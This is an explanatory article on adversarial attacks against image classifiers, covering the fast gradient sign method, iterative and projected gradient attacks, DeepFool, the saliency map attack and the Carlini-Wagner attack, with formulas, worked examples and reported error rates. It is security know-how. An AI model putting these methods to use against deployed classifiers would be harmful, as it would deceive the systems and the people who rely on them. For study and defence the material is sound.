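# Adversarial examples and the one-pixel attack on image classifiers, and how attacks through rating data differ

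## Image classifiers and the discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. In 2013 seven researchers, most of them at Google and New York University, changed a set of pictures so faintly that people could hardly see the difference, and a leading image classifier then labelled every picture an ostrich. The study of such attacks, called adversarial machine learning, began earlier, with spam filters. It also covers attacks on the data a model learns from, such as fake ratings in a recommender system. The arithmetic is still easiest to see in images, because every pixel is a number that an attacker can change a little.

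### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a grey image as one number per pixel and a colour image as three, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The numbers run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. Written in a row, they form a list $x$. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey images, is a list of 784 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, and that the yearly competition used 1,000 of those categories.

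*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a classifier as a function $F$ that takes the list $x$ and returns a list $y$ with one number for each class. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people treat $y_i$ as the probability that the image belongs to class $i$. The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. $F$ also depends on parameters $\theta$, which change during training and stay fixed afterward. AlexNet, the 2012 network used for the ostrich pictures, has 60 million parameters.

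The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label, so it is 0.11 when the probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training holds the images fixed, computes how the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute how the loss changes as each input value changes. These rates of change form the input gradient, $\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}$, which has 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image.

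In a small example, a grey image has three pixels, $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, and belongs to class A rather than class B. The classifier computes a score $z = 2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ and gives class A the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here $z = 0.5$, the probability of A is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The gradient of the loss with respect to the three weights is $(-0.19, -0.19, -0.19)$, so a training step would raise all three. The input gradient is $(-0.76, 0.76, -0.38)$, so darkening the first pixel or brightening the second raises the loss. If an attacker adds the perturbation $r = (-0.3, 0.4, 0)$, the score drops to $-0.9$, the probability of A drops to 0.29, and the label flips to B. The loss rises by 0.77, more than the 0.53 estimated from the starting gradient, because the slope changes over a step this large.

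### How large is a change?

"Slightly" needs a unit. Three measures are common, and they can disagree badly about the same image:

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}, \qquad \|r\|_0 = \text{number of entries with } r_i \neq 0.$$

For $r = (-0.3, 0.4, 0)$, the L∞ size is 0.4, the largest single change. The L2 size, or straight-line length, is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. The L0 size, the number of changed entries, is 2. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner instead define L0 as the number of pixels in which at least one of the three colour values changes.

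The L∞, L2 and L0 measures can rank the same two changes to a CIFAR-10 image differently. Shifting all 3,072 values by 0.01 gives an L∞ size of only 0.01 and an L2 size of about 0.55, but an L0 size of 1,024 pixels, the maximum. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ size of 1, also the maximum, and an L2 size of about 1.73, but an L0 size of only 1 pixel. An attack therefore needs a perturbation budget, a limit on how much the attacker may change, expressed in a stated measure. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three measures matches human perception exactly, but they use them because earlier attacks and defences did.

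### What the attacker wants, sees and controls

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ and succeeds when $C(x') = t$ for the altered image $x'$. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts as success. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target class (a cat may be closer to a dog than to a truck), so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest one and the hardest one. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, instead uses "targeted" for an attack aimed at particular inputs or users, and "error-specific" for an attack that seeks a chosen wrong class.

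An attacker's access to the model matters at least as much as the goal. A white-box attacker has the parameters and can compute the input gradient. A score-based attacker can only submit inputs, called queries, and read the output probabilities. A label-only attacker sees only the predicted label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls label-only attacks "decision-based" and groups them with score-based attacks as "black-box". Black-box attackers know more than the term suggests. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an image classifier already knows what task it performs, roughly what images its makers trained it on, and that its inputs are pixels.

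All of this concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a trained model. Poisoning alters the training data instead, and so changes the model itself. For example, a spammer can evade a filter by adding harmless words to a message, or poison it by getting spam full of ordinary words into its training data, so that it later blocks legitimate mail. In evasion the attacker searches for an input while $\theta$ stays constant, whereas in poisoning $\theta$ depends on the data the attacker inserts, so judging any candidate set of insertions means working out what training on it would produce.

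### From spam filters to photographs

The earliest attacks of this kind on spam filters date from 2004. The filters were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word. An attacker could change the words with the largest weights first, which kept the message readable. By 2010 specialists knew this weakness well, and some of them hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 test of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion its designers could think of worked on only 0.025% of the files, but it was an attack suited to linear models.

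Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper they published in 2013 and put online four years later, used the gradient to design an attack for nonlinear models. Their classifiers compute a score $g(x)$ that is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious input $x^0$, the attacker solves

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

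where $d$ is a distance and $d_{\max}$ the budget. The method takes a small step against the gradient of $g$, pulls the result back if it has gone over budget, and repeats until $g$ stops falling. On MNIST it turned a "3" into a "7" for a linear classifier, with a total change of at most 5,000 grey levels, 2.5% of the most that an image of that size could change. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7.

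The PDF experiment was closer to real use. The classifiers counted keywords in each file, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker who didn't know the classifier's parameters did nearly as well by training a substitute on just 100 files, labelled by querying the real classifier, and attacking the substitute. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was near zero and the search stalled. Evasion became much more frequent when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known legitimate files, so a failed attack may only show that the search was poor.

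Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the same phenomenon from elsewhere. They wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and looked for the smallest change that would move an image into another class. By Biggio and Roli's account they expected to see visible changes to the object or its background. For an image $x$ and a chosen label $l$, they posed the problem

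$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ returns the label and $m$ is the number of values in the image. The last condition keeps every value within the legal range. The condition on the label is the awkward one, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope. So they replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_r \; c\,\|r\| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x + r, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

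The loss is for the *wrong* label $l$, so reducing it pushes the image towards that class. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty on the size of the change. For each value of $c$ they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, and they searched over $c$ for a small perturbation that still produced the label $l$. This would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the perturbations they found give only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one.

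For every network and every image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original and that the network misclassified. They measured distortion as the L2 size of the change divided by the square root of the number of values, which is a kind of average change per value. Over 64 AlexNet examples it came to 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 took two small neural networks from almost no errors to misclassifying every image. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either network. Noise of size 1 left the digits barely readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. The errors depend on the direction of the change, and random sampling around an image will hardly ever find a direction that causes them.

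The stranger finding was that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two halves. Networks A and B had different layouts and learned from the same half; network C had A's layout and learned from the other half. On unaltered test digits all three made about 2% errors. They then altered the test digits to fool A, and gave them to all three:

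| Change to the test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation computed for A, size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations that fool A have a modest effect on C. When enlarged, the same perturbations make C fail on 43% of digits, although C shares no training images with A and noise of equal size has no effect. Perturbations computed for one of the small neural networks did not carry over to a heavily constrained linear classifier, which got 21.1% of the perturbed images wrong and 21.2% of the unaltered ones. The paper's measurements covered only simple networks on digits, and it gave only first impressions of convolutional networks, the kind that people use on photographs.

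An attacker who cannot see inside a model can still train another one, attack that, and submit the result to the original, a conclusion Biggio and colleagues had already reached with their 100 PDF files. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that alters the label, which measures how sensitive a network is, while Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked for the most confident error within that limit. Biggio and Roli argue that only the fixed limit suits a security test, because a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary, and the average size of the smallest perturbation gives no guarantee about the worst case.

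Both methods are now obsolete. L-BFGS had to run a slow optimisation for every image, and within a year *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) had replaced it with a single gradient step, the fast gradient sign method. It still matters whether an attacker finds the perturbation with or without gradients, and whether the attacker must be able to change the input being classified, as in every 2013 experiment, or only some of the training data.

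## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The method fixes the size of the change in advance and computes only its direction, from a single input gradient. Carlini and Wagner stress that it is designed for speed and, unlike L-BFGS, is not designed to find the smallest perturbation.

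### The signed step

The attacker starts with an image $x$, its true label $y$ and a budget $\epsilon$, the most by which any one value may change. One pass of backpropagation, the procedure that training also uses to compute gradients, gives the input gradient. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry (+1, −1 or 0), multiplies the signs by $\epsilon$, and adds the result to the image. Any value that ends up below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1, a step called clipping:

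$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x, y))\big).$$

Throwing away the sizes looks wasteful. A pixel that hardly affects the loss gets the same change as one that affects it a lot. The reason lies in the L∞ limit. Write $g$ for the input gradient and treat the loss as linear near $x$, so that a perturbation $r$ raises it by

$$g \cdot r = \sum_i g_i r_i, \qquad |r_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

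The limit applies to each entry separately, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The term $g_i r_i$ is at most $\epsilon |g_i|$, which it reaches when $r_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The total is then $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, the largest possible within the limit. Under an L2 limit, a larger change to one entry would leave less room to change the others, and the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient itself.

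All this assumes that the loss is linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, state that the signed step is guaranteed to be optimal if the gradient is constant throughout the box of permitted changes. For a linear classifier, only the signs need to be constant, and they are, because each weight always pushes the score in the same direction. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) shows that more steps would gain nothing in this case.

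For the three-pixel classifier from the previous section, with score $z = 2x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$, the signs of the input gradient are $(-1, 1, -1)$. With a budget of 0.15, the signed step changes $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.35, 0.65, 0.35)$. The score drops from 0.5 to −0.25, the probability of class A drops from 0.62 to 0.44, and the label flips. Changing all three pixels produces a wrong label with less than half the L∞ size of the earlier perturbation, which left the third pixel unchanged.

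For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class $t$ and steps the other way, because that loss now has to fall:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x, t))\big).$$

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) sets the target class $t$ to the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many errors would otherwise be uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Neither form of the attack guarantees a wrong label, so the attacker checks the result after taking the step.

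### How small changes add up

A simple example is a linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images, with 3,072 inputs. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means class A. The attack can change each input by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight brightness steps. We assume that no input is close enough to 0 or 1 for clipping to matter.

To lower the score, the signed step moves every value against its weight. Each one contributes only $0.01 \times 0.0314 = 0.000314$, but all the contributions have the same sign, so together they shift the score by

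$$3{,}072 \times 0.000314 \approx 0.96.$$

An image with a score of 0.5 goes to −0.46, and the probability of class A falls from 0.62 to 0.39.

If each value instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of $n$ independent terms of size $a$ and random sign has a standard deviation of $a\sqrt{n}$, which here is $0.000314 \times 55.4 \approx 0.017$. A typical random perturbation moves the probability of class A by less than half a percentage point. Flipping the label would require a shift of 0.5 in the score, or about 29 standard deviations. The signed step shifts the score more than a typical random one by a factor of $n/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 55, although both images differ from the original by the same amount under all three measures of size.

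The same calculation gives a factor of 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The gap is smaller for real classifiers because their weights differ in size. In general, the signed step shifts the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ and the random one by about $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, so there would be no gap if the classifier depended on a single pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this accumulation to explain adversarial examples. If the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. An ordinary image file stores 8 bits per value and discards anything finer than 1/255, so a classifier ought to ignore smaller changes, but a linear classifier with enough inputs can't. The argument assumes that the weights stay the same size as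 inputs are added. If they shrink so that $\sum_i w_i^2$ stays fixed, the signed shift grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, but the random shift doesn't grow at all, so the ratio between them is the same. This also fits the earlier finding that networks which failed on every carefully altered digit performed well under larger random noise.

Extending this from linear classifiers to deep networks is a hypothesis, and it went against the common suspicion that extreme nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. The reasoning was that engineers choose nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The rectified linear unit, for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If networks behave almost linearly, an attack that is exact for linear models should work on them too.

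They offered some direct evidence by adding the signed perturbation to one MNIST digit at many strengths and plotting the network's score for each class. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong label held over a wide range of strengths, so the adversarial images along that line formed a broad region rather than a few isolated pockets. Goodfellow's *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for a general audience, shows a similar plot for a picture of a car, where the scores are linear far from the original image. This doesn't establish how straight the lines are close to the image, where an attacker with a small perturbation budget must stay.

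The hypothesis also suggests that separate models make the same mistakes because each has learned something close to the same linear classifier. The researchers tested this by giving two shallow models digits altered to fool a deep network. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a strongly nonlinear model. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of the shared errors, but not all of them. Others have since proposed different explanations.

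### Error rates and the panda

The main experiments applied one signed step to test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Several rows below are for maxout networks, which are deep networks in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Data | Model | Budget $\epsilon$ | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression (linear) | 0.25 | 99% | not reported |
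| MNIST | Softmax regression (linear, ten classes) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Twelve maxout networks, averaged | 0.25 | 91.1% | not reported |
| MNIST | Radial basis function network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On unaltered 3s and 7s, the logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6%. Averaging twelve networks, which should cancel out their individual quirks, hardly helped. Unlike the other models, the radial basis function network had almost no confidence in its wrong answers, though it misclassified more than half of the altered digits. Its units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, which makes it far from linear, so this result fits the linear hypothesis. However, such networks are also poor at recognising ordinary variation in images.

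The budgets in the table are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, eight times the budget in the worked example. The argument for allowing this much change is that the digits are essentially ink or no ink, and people read the altered ones easily. The CIFAR-10 budget doesn't convert into brightness steps, because it applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5 and not to pixels between 0 and 1. These error rates show that the attack works on images people can still read, but not that it works with changes nobody can see.

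*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* demonstrates this with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a signed step with a budget of 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look identical to a human. The paper also shows the perturbation on its own. It looks like coloured static rather than a gibbon, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

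The panda example is a single image, so it doesn't give an error rate. It also required unusual access to the network's input. Goodfellow explains that the attack altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, by too little to change the 8-bit picture. According to *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), an ordinary PNG file can't store such a small change. An attacker who saved the altered image as a PNG and uploaded it to a website would therefore upload the original panda.

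Larger tests on ImageNet used budgets of whole brightness steps, which an image file can store. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a later Google network, and found error rates of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. A change of two brightness steps is very hard to see, so a single gradient step works at that scale on most photographs. Increasing the budget sixteenfold made the attack only slightly more effective.

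### Where one step goes wrong

Every change that a budget of 8 permits, a budget of 16 permits too, so a perfect attack can never do worse when its budget grows. The single step can. In the same study, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio aimed at the least likely class and counted how many images Inception v3 still classified correctly. They compared one full step with an attack that takes many small signed steps and computes a new gradient after each:

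| Budget, in brightness steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Accuracy after repeated steps | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At a perturbation budget of 16, nearly every image had a perturbation that would make the classifier mislabel it, but the single gradient step failed to find one for about three images in ten.

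The cause is curvature. The linear estimate is the first part of a longer expansion,

$$\mathrm{loss}(x + r) \approx \mathrm{loss}(x) + g \cdot r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r,$$

where the matrix $H$ records how each entry of the gradient changes as each input changes. If the step doubles in length, the linear term doubles but the curvature term quadruples, so the estimate gets worse as the budget grows. The signed step also goes as far as the budget allows in every input at once. In the 3,072-input example its L2 size is about 1.74, almost exactly that of turning one black pixel white.

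Two made-up losses show how a single gradient step can fail. Suppose first that changing one input by $r$ changes the loss by $r - 5r^2$. The slope at the start is positive, so the attacker increases the input. A step of 0.1 gives the largest possible increase in the loss, 0.05. A step of 0.2 overshoots and leaves the loss unchanged, and a longer step lowers the loss, which helps the classifier. Now suppose that two inputs interact, and the loss changes by $r_1 + r_2 - 20 r_1 r_2$. Both slopes are positive, so with a budget of 0.1 the signed step raises both inputs by 0.1 and gains nothing. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 would have gained 0.2. The signs are wrong because each was computed as though the other input would stay fixed.

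On real networks, the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to which step will increase the loss. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) used half of a perturbation budget of 16/256 for a step with random signs, computed the gradient at the new point, and used the other half for a step along the signs of that gradient. This raised the error rate of Inception v3 to 80.0%, from 69.6% for the ordinary single step, with the same total budget and one gradient computation. They infer that the loss is usually less smooth very close to the image than slightly farther away. This is compatible with the straight lines in plots that extend far from the image.

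The failure is most severe in models adversarially trained on single-step examples. Such training can teach a model to resist small changes, or it can distort the loss surface so that the single step no longer causes an error. On a version of Inception v3 trained this way, Tramèr and colleagues measured an error rate of 26.6% for the plain step and 64.8% when a random half-step came first. Two successive gradient steps produced an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attack more than a first step along the gradient.

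Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed the change while training a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. This cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass through the training images. Accuracy under the single step rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under repeated steps fell from 40.1% to zero.

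In *SORA*, a study of how to prevent this collapse, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed model with steps of different lengths. As the step grew, the model's accuracy fell and then rose again. A step of 2/255 caused many errors, while a step of 6/255 caused few. Some full-length steps left the image with a lower loss than before the attack, as in the overshoot example. A tester who tried only the full step would have judged this model secure.

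## Repeated and optimised gradient attacks, and the defences tested against them

A single gradient step is inaccurate when the loss function is curved. Taking shorter steps and computing a new gradient after each one reduces the error, and the main attacks published between 2015 and 2017 all do this in some form. Some look for the highest loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change to the image, while others look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

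### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. It starts at the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats a small signed step:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x_k, y))\big).$$

The clipping brings every value back to within $\epsilon$ of its original and into the legal range for a pixel. The step size $\alpha$ was 1 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The number of steps was the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, which gives 10 steps for $\epsilon = 8$ and 20 for $\epsilon = 16$. A value can then change by the full $\epsilon$ with a few steps left over for corrections.

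The method is designed to follow a curved loss, and it does so well. But it always starts from the original image, where the gradient can be misleading, so repeated runs give the same result. Kurakin and colleagues saw no further gain from raising the budget above 48 brightness steps. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the method's finer perturbations survive being photographed less well than those of the fast gradient sign method.

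Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from a random point within the budget. Their attack, projected gradient descent, has almost the same update:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x_k, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x + \text{random perturbation}.$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves a point to the nearest permitted one. Under an L∞ limit, this is the same clipping as before. Under an L2 limit, it shortens any perturbation longer than the limit without changing its direction.

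The two-input loss from the discussion of curvature shows why the random start helps. Changing the inputs by $r_1$ and $r_2$ changed this loss by $r_1 + r_2 - 20r_1r_2$, and with a budget of 0.1 the single signed step did not increase it. The gradient at any point is $(1 - 20r_2,\; 1 - 20r_1)$. Suppose the original input is $(0.5, 0.5)$, so both values must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Let the step size be 0.08 and the random start be $(0.52, 0.57)$.

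| | Gradient | Signs | Before projection | After projection | Loss gained so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | – | – | (0.52, 0.57) | 0.062 |
| Step 1 | (−0.4, 0.6) | (−1, +1) | (0.44, 0.65) | (0.44, 0.60) | 0.16 |
| Step 2 | (−1.0, 2.2) | (−1, +1) | (0.36, 0.68) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.20 |

In step 1 the projection pulls back only the second value, from 0.65 to 0.60. In step 2 it pulls back both values, and the attack ends in a corner of the permitted square, at the highest loss within it.

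The basic iterative method can't get there. From $(0.5, 0.5)$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, so it moves to $(0.58, 0.58)$, where the gradient is $(-0.6, -0.6)$ and the next step returns it to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Shorter steps wouldn't help, because the two values always change by the same amount and the attack never leaves the diagonal. Some random starts also fail with steps this long. A start at $(0.52, 0.51)$, for example, alternates between two points, which is why careful attackers use short steps and several starts.

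Climbing the loss surface this way only guarantees a local maximum, and there might be a much higher one elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues looked for higher maxima by running the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs reached different maxima that were far apart, with nearly perpendicular perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima. The experiment can't rule out a rare, isolated maximum, and it provides little evidence about networks whose gradients don't lead uphill, where projected gradient descent fails.

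### The smallest change

A fixed budget yields a success rate. To learn how close an image lies to a wrong label, an attacker has to minimise the change instead, as Szegedy and colleagues did with L-BFGS in 2013, slowly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found a much faster way, using the fact that for a linear classifier the answer is a formula. If the score is $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and the label depends on its sign, the decision boundary is the flat surface where $f(x) = 0$. The distance to it and the shortest perturbation that reaches it are

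$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

The three-pixel classifier has weights $(2, -2, 1)$, whose length is 3, and it gives the image $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ a score of 0.5. The image is therefore $0.5/3 \approx 0.17$ from the boundary, and the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is about $(-0.11, 0.11, -0.06)$. The hand-picked perturbation $(-0.3, 0.4, 0)$ was three times as long.

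A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With more than two classes, it computes the gap between the scores of each other class $k$ and the current label, along with the gradient of that gap. It divides the size of the gap by the length of the gradient to estimate the distance to class $k$, then moves toward the nearest class. Because the search tends to stop exactly on the boundary, DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross it.

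On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the image's L2 size, while the signed step needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images. Measuring by L2 favours DeepFool, since the signed step is designed for L∞. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image on a graphics card of the time, ten times as long as a single signed step. On a CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds, while L-BFGS took more than 50 to find perturbations that were about equally small. DeepFool may not find the smallest change, because each jump is greedy. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used attack toolkit, points out that the attacker also can't choose which wrong label the network gives.

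Both DeepFool and the signed-step attacks normally change nearly every pixel a little. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, set out to change a few pixels a lot. Their Jacobian saliency map attack needs the derivative of every class score with respect to every input, a table that mathematicians call the Jacobian. Write $Z_j$ for the score of class $j$ and $t$ for the target. The attack rates each pixel $i$ by

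$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \;\text{ or }\; \displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t} \dfrac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i} > 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t} \dfrac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A pixel gets a high rating if brightening it raises the target's score and lowers the sum of the other scores. The attack sets the highest-rated pixels to full brightness, recomputes the ratings and repeats until the label is $t$ or it reaches its pixel limit.

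Very few single pixels pass both conditions, so the attack rates pairs. For example, one pixel might raise the target's score by 5 per unit of brightness but also raise the others by 0.1, while a second lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 2. Each pixel scores zero alone, but the pair scores well because together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 1.9.

On MNIST, the attack produced its target label 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. It took less than a second per digit. On larger images, the search over pairs of pixels takes too much computation. An input for Inception v3 has about 268,000 values, and Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take $2^{36}$ operations, or about 69 billion. When they rated pixels individually instead, the success rate fell so low that they recorded the attack as failing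 completely on ImageNet.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the formulation of Szegedy and colleagues, which adds a penalty for the wrong label to the size of the change, and asked which penalty works best. They tried seven. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, was among the worst, and the best ones used the raw class scores $Z$, known as logits. A final step called softmax turns these into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For a target $t$ their attack solves

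$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. If "cat" scores 5 and the target "dog" scores 3, then $f$ is 2, and it reaches 0 when the two scores are equal. With $\kappa = 0$ the penalty stops there, and the rest of the search can go towards shrinking the change. With a larger $\kappa$, the penalty keeps falling until the target's score leads by that margin, which gives more confident errors.

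A penalty based on probabilities works badly because softmax is almost flat around an image that the network classifies confidently. For one such penalty, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. The constant $c$ therefore had to be very large for the search to move at all, but it was then half a million times too large near the end, when the search should have been making the perturbation smaller.

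Even with a good penalty, $c$ must be chosen carefully. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1, and when $c$ was above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the smallest $c$ that produces the target label. They found it by binary search, lowering $c$ after a success and raising it after a failure. In their comparison of penalties, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each image, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value.

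They also had to keep the pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping can leave a value outside the range, where small changes have no effect and the gradient is zero. So they wrote each pixel as $x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which lies in the range for any number $w_i$, and searched over $w$ instead. At the end they rounded every value to a whole brightness step and repaired any damage to the attack by adjusting one value at a time. Their examples therefore still work after being saved as an ordinary image file, unlike the famous panda example.

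The attack never failed on ordinary networks. Under L0 and L2, its changes were between a half and a tenth the size of those from the best earlier attacks. The L∞ version could make a classifier assign any chosen label to an ImageNet photograph by changing only the lowest bit of each value, a single brightness step. The L0 version starts with every pixel available to change and repeatedly rules out the one that contributes least to the result. To reach a random target on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for the saliency map attack. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target for each image, it changed an average of 5.9 pixels.

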